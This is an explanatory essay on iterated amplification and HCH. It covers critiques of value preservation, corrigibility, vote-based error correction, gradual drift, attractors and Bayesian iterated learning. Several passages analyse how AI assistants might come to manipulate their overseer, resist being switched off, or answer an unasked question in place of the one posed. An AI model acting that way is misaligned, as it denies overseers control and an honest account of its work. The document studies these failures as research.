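Yudkowsky also objected that the scheme has no outside standard of success. Christiano had offered AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go, as a model of amplification. AlphaGo searches ahead from a position, trains a network to predict the result of the search, then searches further with the improved network. Each round resembles amplification followed by distillation. But the rules of Go determine who won every game, and Yudkowsky credits AlphaGo's reliability to that fixed standard.

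He then imagined a network whose moves get somewhat better the longer it runs. Someone trains a second network to jump straight to the state the first would reach after 100 steps, lets it continue from there for another 200 steps, and so on. If the original network cannot keep improving forever, this procedure will not make it do so, and no outside score would reveal the failure. The only measure of how well the network is playing is its own evaluation, or whatever evaluation it converges to. He thinks human deliberation in the scheme has the same problem.

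Christiano agreed that amplification can't do better than letting the person think for as long as they like. He didn't see this as a strong objection, because he thinks that even people who each have only a short time will eventually converge on good enough answers to the questions we face. This answer to the Go example is a prediction about what long chains of human thought will settle on. Yudkowsky accepted something like it for a civilization of long-lived Christianos, which he believed could do nice things, but not for people with an IQ of 90 who live one day. He doubted that any number of them would invent the wheel.

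The rules for winning at Go also don't depend on the player, whereas the person in amplification judges answers with the assistant's help. A participant in Christiano's contest suggested testing how much this matters by altering AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, so that the rules for winning do depend on the player, and seeing whether training becomes unstable.

### Keeping alignment at every step

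Christiano did not expect alignment to survive by default. He once wrote that a giant organization of aligned agents can be unaligned, and that even one aligned person can produce an unaligned result by carrying out a long computation. He hoped to preserve alignment inductively. A proof by induction shows that a statement is true of the first case, and that whenever it is true of one case it is true of the next, so it is true of every case. Here the first case is a weak assistant that imitates a careful person. The inductive step would show that a person with many copies of an aligned assistant forms an aligned system, and that this system is clever enough to oversee the training of a slightly better assistant.

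In an earlier exchange with Yudkowsky, Christiano said that the aim was never to suddenly add alignment to an extremely powerful system. Before anyone builds an aligned AI with an IQ of 200, they can build one with an IQ of 199, so the gap between overseer and trainee stays small. This answers part of the composition argument, because someone only has to understand each system with help from the one before, rather than understand the final system unaided.

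The argument now depends entirely on the step from one assistant to the next, and Christiano said that this part "isn't trivial". In case alignment alone doesn't carry over, he proposed either changing how the person and the copies work together or looking for a stronger property that does carry over, though nobody had named such a property.

The alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong argued that "preserving alignment" isn't even a valid concept, because alignment depends on circumstances. A spam filter is aligned as long as it can't affect which messages people send. Write Aₙ for the assistant after n rounds, Tₙ for the tasks it does and Pₙ for the actions open to it. Armstrong thinks a developer could probably guarantee this:

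If Aₙ is aligned on Tₙ with Pₙ, then Aₙ₊₁ is aligned on Tₙ with Pₙ.

However, the scheme uses each new assistant for harder tasks and gives it more power. It needs this instead:

If Aₙ is aligned on Tₙ with Pₙ, then Aₙ₊₁ is aligned on Tₙ₊₁ with Pₙ₊₁.

Good behaviour on past tasks is some evidence of good behaviour on future ones, but not proof. A contest entrant similarly objected that alignment matters most in extreme situations, which developers can't easily test, so even the first step might fail unnoticed.

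Armstrong next gives an example of why harder tasks are a problem for divided work in particular. An assistant is driving a good person to an important meeting and a pigeon is in the road. Whether to run over the bird depends on whether it is a common pigeon or the last male passenger pigeon. The assistant can judge this only if it knows the wider context, or if its instructions cover every trade-off it might meet. Giving everyone the full context defeats the purpose of dividing the work, and Armstrong thinks writing complete instructions is as hard as the original alignment problem.

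He also described how the person at the top could lose control without anyone rebelling. That person is like a king whose ministers summarize the world for him and predict what each policy would do. By choosing what to stress, the ministers can steer him to almost any decision using only true statements. They don't need to conspire, because a shared bias is enough. The king's own preferences also contain gaps and contradictions, and he settles these based on whatever the summaries bring to mind. In a tree, all the ministers are Hugh, so they share all his biases.

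Selection can also enter through ordinary habits. If the person consults several assistants and accepts the first plan he likes, training on the result favours assistants that win his approval fastest, and after a few rounds they may be very good at manipulating him. Or a copy may trust himself but not the copies above him, who have more power but understand his task less well. Perhaps with the best of motives, he asks his assistants for wording that will persuade the others. Armstrong concluded that each round is a step in a random walk through possible minds, judged only by imperfect local criteria, and he saw no reason to expect the walk to end anywhere good. He thought other researchers might find a principled fix for agents that arise inside the system. He was much more worried about getting human preferences right, though he thought ten or so rounds of amplification might make a person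 better at that problem.

### Preserving helpfulness instead of values

The commenter Wei Dai pointed out to Armstrong that his critique left out corrigibility, an idea on which Christiano relies heavily. In this debate, corrigible assistants are ones that try to help the user and keep the user in control. The assistants need to be corrigible, but they don't need a copy of Hugh's values. A corrigible assistant that misunderstands Hugh will let him correct it, whereas an assistant that pursues slightly wrong values has a reason to prevent the correction. Christiano thinks training for corrigibility is closer to breeding an animal for docility than to breeding it to care about some particular complicated thing.

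Each step of the work has to be corrigible. In Christiano's examples, a member of the system should ask for the fastest corrigible way to make the user some toast, or for a way together with its pros and cons, but never just the fastest way. If his planning leads him to conclude that he must stop a human from switching him off, he should recognize that step as bad. He should ask what to do given his best guess at the user's values, which leaves room to check with the user, rather than work out those values and then ask which behaviour is best by them.

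This weakens the composition argument in one respect. A member who doesn't understand Hessian-free optimization may still be able to see that a step would deceive the user or take away his power to intervene. But many steps can each look harmless and together leave the user unable to follow what is going on, so the whole can still differ from its parts. Corrigibility also depends on the original person. Wei Dai conceded that the scheme will not work if that person is a fanatic who wants to impose his views on the user.

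Christiano and one commenter tested the idea with a thought experiment in which humans do their best to be safe and helpful assistants to aliens. Christiano thought a reasonable training procedure would make this possible. The commenter first doubted that humans could master all the details of an alien culture, but changed his mind because he thought there were few ways to cause an existential catastrophe and most were easy to spot. He still thought the assistants might accidentally manipulate the aliens. This is the main worry for value drift, since it can change what the aliens want without causing anything they would recognize as a disaster.

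Armstrong was not persuaded. He had repeatedly failed to make strong versions of corrigibility work, for reasons he considered fundamental, and he said that corrigibility does nothing to resolve inconsistent human values. Another difficulty depends on how one reads HCH. A tree that serves as an assistant has a user outside it to help and obey, but if the tree defines Hugh's enlightened judgment, deferring to Hugh doesn't determine what he would conclude on reflection. At some point a copy has to decide how much the hen's suffering matters, and he can't work that out from his wish to be helpful.

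### When good people ignore the question

A system that fully keeps its members' values may stop answering questions, as the alignment researcher Joe Collman pointed out. His argument began with debate, a training scheme in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a human judge picks the winner. Imagine a judge who wants his decisions to have the best consequences for the world. One debater ignores the question and offers something far more valuable, such as a cure for a type of cancer. The judge picks the cure, knowing that his decision also trains future debaters to make similar offers. Skilled debaters can nearly always offer something more valuable than the answer, so the winning output will usually have little to do with the question.

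In *Optimal play in human-judged Debate usually won't answer your question*, Collman was more than 99% confident that this happens under optimal play with such judges. He was about 70% sure that he had not overlooked a trivial fix and that developers could not safely ignore the problem.

The same reasoning applies to HCH if Hugh is altruistic. In a contrived example from a later discussion, Hugh knows that answering "42" will save the world and that any other answer will doom it. When asked for the capital of France, he answers "42", and so does a faithful imitation of him. In practice the effect would be less dramatic. For example, someone might ask the tree about hen housing, and the copies might instead answer a question nobody asked because they decide that this would benefit the world a thousand times more. Collman regards HCH as less clear-cut than debate, because amplification is meant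 to scale up a corrigible assistant, which has a reason to stick to what the user asked.

In this case, the tree preserves Hugh's values, and those values lead to output that looks like a malfunction. Anyone who judges a tree by whether it answers as expected could mistake this for value drift.

One response is that a first system can be meek. It should do whatever research people ask for, even if they ask poor questions, and help them build a better system later. Critics reply that the original reason to trust the system was that it does what a good person would do, and a meek system has to do something else whenever a good person would depart from the task. Its designers could accept only answers that stick to the question, but that would not change what Hugh wants. If he knows that "42" will save the world and the rules forbid him to say it, he will look for a permitted answer that gets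 the message across.

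## How fast do errors accumulate, and can repetition remove them?

Even if every copy of Hugh sticks to the question and applies his own values to it, he will sometimes make mistakes. He may misread a figure, drop a qualification or delete his working, as the fourth copy did in the five-day chain. In a long enough chain, such mistakes will happen even without a persuasive argument or a self-reinforcing pattern to cause them.

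### The chance of a clean run

Suppose that each step of a chain goes wrong with probability e, that the steps are independent, and that nobody ever repairs a mistake. One step is right with probability 1 − e, so the chance that all N steps are right is

(1 − e)ᴺ.

If e, the chance of an error at each step, is 1%, a chain of 69 steps has about a 50% chance of containing no errors. For a chain of 1,000 steps, that chance falls to 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%, and the chain contains ten errors on average. If the copies make errors a tenth as often, so that e is 0.1%, the chance of an error-free chain rises to 37% over 1,000 steps but falls to about 0.005% over 10,000.

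The assumption that nobody repairs errors is pessimistic. Suppose the notes rest on one fact, and each copy has a 1% chance of garbling it when it is right and a 5% chance of restoring it when it is wrong. As the chain grows, the chance that the notes are right levels off at 5/(5 + 1), or about 83%. But a copy needs evidence to repair an error, and the fifth copy of Hugh had little chance of correcting the figure of 1/4 because the working was gone.

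Errors also accumulate in trees. If Hugh consults ten assistants, each of which independently fails 1% of the time, and one bad reply is enough to spoil his answer, he fails almost 10% of the time. In iterated amplification, a new assistant then learns to imitate Hugh's answers, so the failure rate grows nearly tenfold per round while it is small. A rate that starts at one in a million reaches 63% after six rounds.

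### Voting at each step

Engineers who build fault-tolerant computers run a calculation three times and take the majority answer. Christiano proposed a similar method for deliberation, called reliability amplification, in which several copies of the deliberator answer each step and a vote decides which answer is used in the next step.

With five copies, the vote fails only if at least three of them err at the same step. For independent errors, the chance of this is

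10e³(1 − e)² + 5e⁴(1 − e) + e⁵,

which is about one in 100,000 when e is 1%. Over 1,000 steps, the chance that every vote goes right is then about 99%, compared with 0.004% for single copies.

In *universality and security amplification*, Christiano considers a failure worse than an arithmetic slip. He imagines that one day in a million he might feel an irresistible urge to watch the world burn, and hopes that a group of copies of himself would contain the damage. Counting identical answers is not enough, because sensible people may propose different sensible actions. Instead, three copies talk for a while, each proposes an action, and each then approves or rejects all three proposals. If one copy has turned against the others, the scheme works only to the extent that the two honest copies can recognize each other's proposals as good. This is easier with copies of one person, since the rogue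 is no cleverer than the others. However, each copy spends part of his day arguing and has less time to think.

Voting can offset the errors that amplification adds only if the starting error rate is low enough. Suppose each round of amplification multiplies a small error rate ε by ten, and a vote among three copies then turns the new rate q into about 3q². The error rate after one round is about 300ε², which is smaller than ε only if ε is below 1/300. An assistant that fails once in 1,000 times improves from round to round, while one that fails once in 100 times gets worse and fails more than 80% of the time after three rounds.

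### When the copies err together

Voting works in these calculations because the copies make their errors independently. If the error rate is still 1% but all five copies share a tenth of the errors, then at one step in 1,000, on average, something in the notes misleads every copy and the vote is unanimous for the wrong answer. The chance of completing 1,000 steps without a shared error is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 36.8%, and the remaining independent errors lower the chance that every vote is correct to about 36.5%.

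| Copies voting at each step | Success over 1,000 steps, all errors independent | Success over 1,000 steps, a tenth of errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004% | 0.004% |
| 3 | 74% | 29% |
| 5 | 99.0% | 36.5% |
| 9 | 99.999% | 36.8% |

More copies barely help after the fifth. To get back to 99%, shared errors would have to be about a hundred times rarer.

Statisticians often describe this loss with an effective number of votes. If the average correlation between two voters' errors is ρ, then n voters are worth

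n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a study of language models on competition mathematics, gives the example of eight attempts with a correlation of 0.3, which count as 2.6. As n grows, the formula approaches 1/ρ, so at a correlation of 0.1 a thousand voters are worth about ten, as *Odds Law* (2026) points out.

The chain with a tenth of its errors shared has a correlation of almost exactly 0.1, and here the effective number overstates how reliable the vote is. Ten independent copies with a 1% error rate would almost never lose a vote to their own errors, yet this chain fails nearly two times in three. The effective number measures how much the split of votes fluctuates, but the failure of a long chain depends on the rare step at which all the copies are wrong.

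A theorem in *Odds Law* shows that as a committee grows, its error rate falls to exactly the probability that the shared cause pushes each member's accuracy below one half. A shared cause that lowers accuracy but leaves it above one half does no lasting harm, because a large enough committee will still find the right answer. If the shared cause makes each member more likely to be wrong than right, voting increases the error rate. When each member has a 60% chance of being wrong, a majority vote of five is wrong 68% of the time, and a vote of 101 is wrong about 98% of the time.

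There is plenty of evidence that language models share errors, even when they come from different developers. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine models was worth 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a multiple-choice question wrongly picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions.

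Copies of a single model should be worse at removing errors than a mixed panel. In the mathematics study, one model with one prompt repeated its systematic mistakes whatever the random seed. Telling different copies to use different strategies, such as starting with small cases or working backwards, did not help.

### Why copies of one person share their biases

One copy of Hugh may have a lapse of attention that the next doesn't, but every copy has the same upbringing, memories and habits of thought, and so the same biases about what matters. The third copy in the five-day chain stopped at 1/2 because the question asked how much *less* a hen's suffering matters. Five copies who read that question would probably all have stopped short of 1, so a vote among them would not have removed the bias.

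Christiano makes the same distinction. If a clever argument convinces one copy of Paul to sabotage the group, showing it to ten copies will convince all ten. He treats resistance to such inputs as a separate problem, and his remedy is to ensure that no copy has to consider anything complicated.

The nearest experiment on a political choice comes from Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026), in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*. They gave language models the profiles of thousands of American survey respondents and asked how each person had voted in a presidential election. The models predicted about 85% of individual votes correctly, but their predicted vote shares for some demographic groups were off by ten percentage points or more. Querying a model several times about each respondent and taking the majority answer did not reduce these gaps, because majority voting cannot remove a mistake that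 the model makes in every run. This is only indirect evidence about copies who judge for themselves, since the model was predicting other people's choices and the survey recorded the right answers.

Giving each copy a differently worded question would help the vote remove errors like the one caused by "how much less", but not a bias that Hugh brings to every wording. Replacing some of the copies with other people would help more, because a farmer and a vegetarian are unlikely to have the same blind spots about hens. But the result would then reflect their values as well as Hugh's, so it would no longer show what Hugh would conclude.

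### A million steps without a mistake

Voting can work extremely well under the right conditions. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, leading models nearly always failed with more than five or six disks.

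Each call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small and inexpensive model, handled one move. The prompt contained the rules, a strategy that solves the puzzle, the previous move and the current position. The model returned the next move and the resulting position, which went into the prompt for the next call. At every step, the system collected answers until one had three more votes than any other, and it finished the puzzle without an error.

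If e is the chance that one answer is wrong, and all the wrong answers agree with each other, the chance that N steps succeed with a required lead of k votes is

(1 + (e/(1 − e))ᵏ)⁻ᴺ.

At an error rate of one in 1,000, requiring a lead of three votes gives about a 99.9% chance of completing the million-step puzzle without error, whereas taking a single answer at each step would produce about a thousand errors. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. At an error rate of 1%, a lead of four gives a 99% chance of success over a million steps, and a lead of six gives 99.9% over a billion.

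Shared errors appeared even in this simple task. If errors had been independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on at most one or two steps. The actual number was much higher when the system accepted rambling answers and tried to repair badly formatted ones, so Meyerson and colleagues discarded both kinds. One step still needed 18 votes. The sample wrong answers from that step all came from reading a list of disks from the wrong end and moving disk 13 onto disk 14 when disk 2 was on top. But they differed in how they recorded the new position, and the system counted only exact matches, so the wrong votes split and the right answer won.

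Meyerson and colleagues distinguish executing a known strategy from insight into what the strategy should be, and they mainly tested execution. Their method needs steps small enough that the right answer comes up often and no wrong answer comes up more often. They see insight as open-ended and think some of its uncertainty may be impossible to remove. In preliminary experiments, models also voted on how to split up long multiplications, with good results, though this task still has a right answer.

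### Why value questions are harder to put to a vote

In the puzzle, a correct move is correct whatever the voters think, so researchers could measure the model's error rate before they started and check the result afterwards. A chain working out Hugh's values has no such check. If every copy of Hugh gives hens less weight, whatever the wording and however long he thinks, it is hard to say whether the copies share an error or that is simply what he values. Voting removes departures from Hugh's most common answer, but it doesn't show whether he would stand by that answer after more thought.

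Matching answers are also harder to count on value questions, which have no answer key. Christiano imagines a copy who picks at random among 99 good answers and one bad one. If copies who choose different good answers can't recognize each other's as good, voting can't push the failure rate below 1%. In a moral argument spread over many steps, each copy may also have a plan in his head that the notes don't contain. If a vote picks one copy's first step, only he knows how to continue, and the next vote has nothing to compare. Christiano proposes that the copies write a shared plan that any of them could continue. The Towers of Hanoi system didn't have this problem, because the position of the disks contained everything the next call needed.

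Voting can also remove learning, because it suppresses rare insights as effectively as rare mistakes. Suppose that on any given day a copy of Hugh has a 20% chance of noticing that a newborn baby can't reason either. If five copies work separately and vote, the chance that at least three of them notice is about 6%. Letting the copies talk before they vote should help, since one copy can explain the point to the others, but a mistaken copy could also persuade them.

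*DeliberationBench* (Kaushal and Singh, 2026) compared discussion with simple selection. Five small language models each drafted answers to 270 questions that had reference answers. In the simplest arrangement, a stronger model, GPT-4o, picked the best of the five drafts. In the most elaborate, each draft had a defender, the defenders exchanged rebuttals and closing arguments, and GPT-4o then chose the winner. Simple selection had a win rate of 82.5%, against 13.8% for the debate, which used about two and a half times as much text. The debate did no better when the first drafts disagreed strongly, which is when discussion ought to help most.

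The size of the gap is weaker evidence about deliberation than it seems. GPT-4o picked the answer in the simple arrangement and also judged the contest, so it was partly grading its own choice. A second judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, agreed with GPT-4o only 68.4% of the time. The win rates for these two methods and two others add up to about 100%, which suggests they are shares of a single contest rather than head-to-head comparisons. Kaushal and Singh suspect that the debate lost information in summaries and rewarded persuasive drafts over accurate ones, but they tested neither explanation.

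The simple arrangement also worked by handing the decision to a stronger judge, which a tree or chain of Hughs doesn't have. If the result carries over at all, it suggests that copies should pass several drafts forward intact instead of merging them into one.

### Gradual drift

A moral view usually shifts by degrees, so counting right and wrong steps describes it poorly. A simple alternative treats the view in the notes as a position on a line. Let xₜ be its distance from Hugh's original view after t handovers, in points on a scale where 100 points separate "a hen's suffering doesn't matter" from "it matters as much as a person's". Each copy passes on

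xₜ₊₁ = a·xₜ + noise,

where the noise has an average of zero and a standard deviation (typical size) of σ. The number a is the share of the inherited departure that a copy keeps. If he accepts the notes completely, a is 1. If he gives his own first reaction a weight of 10%, a is 0.9, and the notes feel a pull back towards the original view.

With no pull, the spread of possible positions after t handovers is σ√t. If σ is 1 point, the spread is 10 points after 100 handovers and 32 after 1,000. After 10,000 it would be 100 points, the width of the scale, and Hugh's starting view would hardly matter.

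With a pull back toward Hugh, the spread levels off at σ/√(1 − a²), which is 2.3 points for a = 0.9 and 7.1 for a = 0.99. Even with the weaker pull (a = 0.99), a chain is about as close to Hugh after a million handovers as after a thousand.

A constant bias accumulates differently from noise. Suppose every copy also shifts the view by 0.1 points in the same direction, too little for anyone to notice. Without a pull, the shift adds up to 10 points after 100 handovers, as much as the noise, and to 100 points, the whole scale, after 1,000. With a pull, it settles at 0.1/(1 − a), which is 1 point for a = 0.9 and 10 points for a = 0.99. Averaging the positions of five copies at each step reduces independent noise from 1 point to 0.45 but leaves the shared shift at 0.1.

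There is some evidence that language models behave like the version with a pull. *Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) measured how far the word probabilities of three open models were from those of GPT-4.1 at each turn of a conversation, for instance while the models played customers booking flights. The gap stayed around a steady level, and a large gap tended to shrink on the next turn. Reminding the models of the customer's goal lowered the estimated level for one of them from 20.4 to 17.6. However, the conversations lasted only about ten turns, and random variation also makes an unusually large gap likely to be followed by a smaller one. The gap was measured against a different model, so its steadiness does not show a return to the model's own starting point. The task was also to follow instructions, which is much simpler than keeping to a set of values.

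A strong pull also reverses changes that Hugh would have welcomed. The third copy's argument about the baby moved the notes from 1/10 to 1/2. If every later copy keeps 90% of that change, half of it is gone after seven handovers and almost all of it after 40. But a copy who reads the argument itself, and finds it as convincing as the third copy did, has no reason to move back. So if the notes include the reasons along with the number, a chain can resist noise without losing what earlier copies learned, though the result then depends on which reasons Hugh finds convincing.

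## Where does a long chain of deliberation settle?

In the model of gradual drift, each copy's first reaction pulls the notes back towards Hugh's original view. But the pull could be towards something else. If notes of a certain kind lead a copy to write more notes of the same kind, a long chain may end up with such notes whatever question it started from. The danger to Hugh's values depends on which views or habits a chain settles into, and on whether the starting question affects this.

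### Attractors in a tree

An attractor is a set of messages, small compared with all possible messages, where receiving one makes the reasoner likely to produce another from the same set. The simplest example is silence, because if Hugh receives no question, he does nothing and asks nothing. A very sad letter would be another, if it put Hugh in a mood where he could write only sad letters. Some attractors would be welcome, such as carefully reasoned notes, which may encourage the next copy to reason carefully.

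The word "attractor" comes from the study of systems whose state changes over time according to a rule. *Attractors*, a university handout, gives the examples of a pendulum that slows to rest at a single point and a clock pendulum that repeats the same swing forever. Mathematicians have defined the word in several ways. In *On the Concept of Attractor*, Milnor (1985) compared some of these definitions and proposed another, based on how a system will probably behave in the long run.

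People who discuss HCH sometimes use "strange attractor" to mean an attractor made of weird ideas. In chaos theory, the term means an intricately structured set on which two paths that start very close together soon separate. The worry about HCH is nearly the opposite, that copies who start with very different questions might end up writing the same thing.

A chain applies one operation repeatedly, since each copy's notes are the next copy's input. A tree is more complicated because information travels in both directions. Hugh's answer depends on the question from above and on the replies from copies below him, who start work after he does. However we order the copies, some will depend on others later in the order.

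Passing questions down the tree is still simple repetition, at least until replies come back. The first question a copy sends down can depend only on the question he received, and the same is true of the copy below him. The sequence must eventually reach a copy who asks nothing, or the tree never finishes, but a finite sequence can still contain an attractor. If an alarmed question makes Hugh phrase his own questions in alarm, the alarm can pass down through every level until a copy answers without asking anything.

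The upward half is harder to analyse, because Hugh's answer depends on the question, all the replies and a day of his own thinking. There is almost certainly no small set of replies that would guarantee his answer also fell in that set, whatever the question. The weaker notion of a probable attractor still applies. This is a set that messages usually stay within, given the typical variation in everything else that affects the person.

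An attractor that only probably holds at each step can be lost over a long chain. If each copy that receives a pattern has a 90% chance of passing it on, the pattern has a 39% chance of surviving the nine handovers of a ten-level tree and practically no chance of surviving a thousand. But a pattern may get harder to escape as it becomes more pronounced. If the chance of breaking out is 10% at the first handover and halves at each one after that, the pattern has about an 81% chance of lasting forever.

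How much this matters therefore depends on how deep the tree is, how quickly patterns take hold, and how many attractors there are. If Hugh has billions of tiny attractors, we can predict little about the tree's answer just from knowing that they exist.

### Ordinary human nature, exaggerated

A pattern of flashing lights might be designed so precisely that anyone who sees it feels compelled to reproduce it for the next person. It would still be a poor attractor, because each viewer has to copy it from memory, and after one or two small mistakes it would no longer have that effect.

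A gloomy tone can persist even when it is passed on imperfectly. If one copy writes a slightly less gloomy letter than the one he received, the next copy may still feel low after reading it, and his mood may restore the lost gloom in the letter he writes. An attractor lasts if readers' natural tendencies restore it when it weakens, so lasting attractors should resemble exaggerated versions of familiar human habits.

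This makes them different from adversarial inputs, such as the flashing lights, which someone finds by searching for inputs that make a system fail. Designers probably can't remove every adversarial input, but this may not matter much if nothing in the tree is searching for one. Attractors don't need an adversary, because human nature leads people to them. But a change to the system, such as a longer working day or a different message format, is more likely to remove attractors than adversarial inputs.

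Four kinds of attractor seem plausible for a person in HCH, though all of them are guesses:

- Framings. A copy who reads a problem described in one way tends to describe it in the same way, although he might just as easily have started with another description. The wording "how much less" in Hugh's question about hens could persist like this for the whole length of a chain.
- Persuasive ideas that travel through normal reasoning, such as a convincing case for working on something else, or an apparent solution to the whole problem that seems too important not to pass on. Whether careful people can resist these is a large question in its own right.
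- Emotional style, as with the sad letters.
- Slippery slopes, in which ordinary communication leads a copy to break a sensible rule he had set himself. He had resolved to send only what the question required, but he has just read a very funny joke, or a seductive conspiracy theory.

Only the last kind is bad almost by definition. The others could still make the tree's answers worse, because a pattern lasts if it suits human psychology, whether or not its reasoning is good. There is also little reason to expect a single attractor of good reasoning that would improve the answers to every question.

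Hugh's caution may not help him much. Suppose he suspects that he is stuck in an unproductive way of thinking about animals, so he tells the copies below him to look widely for arguments that might change his mind. The arguments that reach him will tend to be the ones that copies found easiest to believe and pass on, possibly because of an attractor. This risk grows as the search becomes more adventurous.

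### More than one HCH

Instead of following individual messages, we can consider every possible answer at once. HCH meets the same condition as the considered-judgment oracle,

J = R[J],

where R[J] stands for the answers Hugh gives when he can consult J. Mathematicians call a J that meets this condition a fixed point of R.

Repeatedly replacing J with R[J] need not lead to a fixed point. If Hugh always gives the opposite of J's answer, the answers alternate between yes and no forever. The only fixed point in this case is a J that answers yes or no at random with equal probability.

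The more serious problem is having too many fixed points. In the discussion under Christiano's post on HCH, the commenter cousin_it asked whether some of them might be weird. HCH could return a "universal answer", a text that brainwashes its reader into returning the same text. If J answers every question with this text, any copy who consults J also returns it, so J satisfies the definition exactly. In cousin_it's other example, HCH is irrationally convinced that God exists and that there is a proof which nobody can communicate. Each copy might believe this because a source he trusts told him so, and then pass it on to the next copy as a trusted source himself.

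A Harry Potter fan novel by Yudkowsky contains a comic version of the same problem. Harry plans to factor a number with a time machine. He will check the answer he receives from his future self and send back a different one if it is wrong, so he expects the right answer to be the only consistent outcome. Instead he receives a note that says "DO NOT MESS WITH TIME" in shaky handwriting. He is so frightened that he copies it and sends it back, which is also a consistent outcome.

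Christiano, posting as paulfchristiano, conceded that if the queries are not well-founded, meaning that a line of questions can go on forever, then choosing the human does not determine HCH, and there is a whole class of solutions. He added that if one of them is bad, somebody has to rule it out, and he would not count on a method "magically finding the answer".

Limiting the tree to a finite depth removes the ambiguity. Copies on the bottom level have nobody to ask, so their answers depend only on Hugh. Those answers determine what copies on the next level say, and so on up to the top. A universal answer can then appear only if some copy thinks of it himself. In the same thread, Rafael Harth defined the trainable version of HCH the same way, with each level built on the one below.

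Suppose Hugh answers a yes-or-no question by asking three copies of HCH the same question and adopting the majority view. If each copy independently says yes with probability p, Hugh says yes with probability 3p² − 2p³. In an unlimited tree, Hugh and the copies must have the same probability of saying yes, so p = 3p² − 2p³, and the only solutions are 0, 1/2 and 1. HCH could therefore always answer yes, always answer no, or give each answer half the time, and Hugh's own opinion has no effect on the result.

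In a finite tree, the copies at the bottom must answer without consulting other copies. If 70% of them say yes, the chance of a yes is 78% one level up, 88% two levels up and 96% three levels up. The answer exists and is unique at every depth, but Hugh's way of combining replies has turned a mild leaning into near-certainty.

Now suppose Hugh answers from his own judgment half the time and consults three copies the other half. The unlimited tree then has exactly one solution, in which the answer is yes about 80% of the time. Each replacement of J with R[J] shrinks the gap between any two starting points to at most three-quarters of its previous size, so repeating it leads to this solution from any starting point. In this example, HCH has a single answer that reflects Hugh's opinion only because he doesn't always defer to the machine.

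### A theorem about chains

A much more precise result for chains comes from the study of how languages change. Each generation learns a language from examples produced by people who learned it the same way, a process called iterated learning. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, worked out where this process ends up if learners follow the rules of probability.

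Let h be a hypothesis, which can be a language or a moral view, and let d be the data that one learner passes to the next. Every learner has the same prior P(h), the probability they give to h before seeing any data, and knows P(d | h), the probability that someone who holds h would produce d. A learner who receives d works out the posterior probability of each hypothesis by Bayes' rule,

P(h | d) = P(d | h) P(h) / P(d),

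where P(d) is the overall probability of d, averaged over the prior. The learner then adopts a hypothesis at random in proportion to its posterior probability. If h has a posterior probability of 70%, the learner adopts it 70% of the time. Finally, the learner produces new data from the adopted hypothesis and hands them on.

Suppose that at some point in the chain the probability that a learner holds each hypothesis happens to equal the prior. The data passed on then have probability P(d), and the chance that the next learner adopts h is

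Σ P(h | d) P(d) = Σ P(d | h) P(h) = P(h),

adding up over all possible data d. The first step uses Bayes' rule, and the second uses the fact that the probabilities of all the data that a holder of h might produce add up to 1. So once the chain matches the prior, it stays there. A standard result about random processes then shows that the chain approaches the prior from any starting point, provided it can get from any hypothesis to any other and doesn't cycle between them in a fixed order.

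This happens because the starting point affects the chain once, whereas the prior affects every learner's conclusion. Griffiths and Kalish also showed that iterated learning is the same procedure as Gibbs sampling, a method for drawing samples from complicated probability distributions by redrawing one variable at a time.

Suppose Hugh thinks there is a 90% chance that a hen's suffering matters less than equally intense suffering in a person, and a 10% chance that it matters equally. Each copy of Hugh writes one consideration for the next copy, which favours the writer's own view 80% of the time. A copy who reads a consideration for "less" becomes 97% confident of "less", since 0.72/(0.72 + 0.02) ≈ 0.97. A copy who reads a consideration for "equal" is still 69% confident of "less", since 0.18/(0.18 + 0.08) ≈ 0.69.

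Start the chain with a copy who holds "equal". The chance that the next copy adopts "less" is

0.8 × 0.69 + 0.2 × 0.97 ≈ 0.75.

After two steps the chance is 0.87, and after three it is 0.90, the prior. Each handover shrinks the distance from the prior to about 17% of what it was. A chain that starts with "less" converges just as quickly. After three handovers the two chains differ by half a percentage point, so we can infer almost nothing from the last copy's view about where the chain began.

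If each copy passes on more evidence, the chain takes longer to converge but reaches the same result. With ten independent considerations at each handover, a chain that starts with "equal" takes 23 handovers to reach a 75% chance of "less". A view of "equal" lasts about 14 handovers on average, so it behaves like a probable attractor with a limited lifetime. If the considerations were always accurate, the chain would keep whichever view it started with. Griffiths and Kalish call such permanent states sinks.

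The theorem has some support outside mathematics. *Iterated Learning* (2007) reports that chains of human participants learning simple relationships between quantities behaved as the theorem predicts. According to *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026), similar dynamics appear in learners that do not use Bayes' rule, because they too make errors both in learning and in reproducing what they learned. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) is more cautious about neural networks, which it describes as far from ideal Bayesian learners. A chain of them may instead degenerate as the models gradually lose information about the data they started from.

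### Are Hugh's values preserved or erased?

The theorem seems reassuring at first because even if someone completely corrupted the notes on the first day, a few days later the copies would hold each view as often as Hugh would without any notes. If the prior represents Hugh's values, such a chain can't drift from them for long.

But the same process removes whatever the chain has learned, as a strong pull did in the model of gradual drift. Suppose the first copy holds "equal" because of the argument about the newborn baby. If his successors pass on only their own fresh considerations, then three handovers later the chance of "equal" is back to 10%, as if nobody had thought of the baby. A million days of deliberation would produce an opinion that Hugh could have given at the start of the first day, which hardly counts as enlightened judgment.

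The prior also differs from Hugh's values. Griffiths and Kalish say that it reflects every factor that affects how easily a learner considers a hypothesis, including knowledge from other subjects and limits on working memory. Suppose the moral theory that best fits Hugh's values has nine parts, and he can't hold nine parts in his head in one day. That theory would have a low prior, and the chain would spend most of its time on simpler theories that fit his values less well. Hugh presumably wouldn't call this learning, so by the definition of value drift, the chain would have drifted to its own prior.

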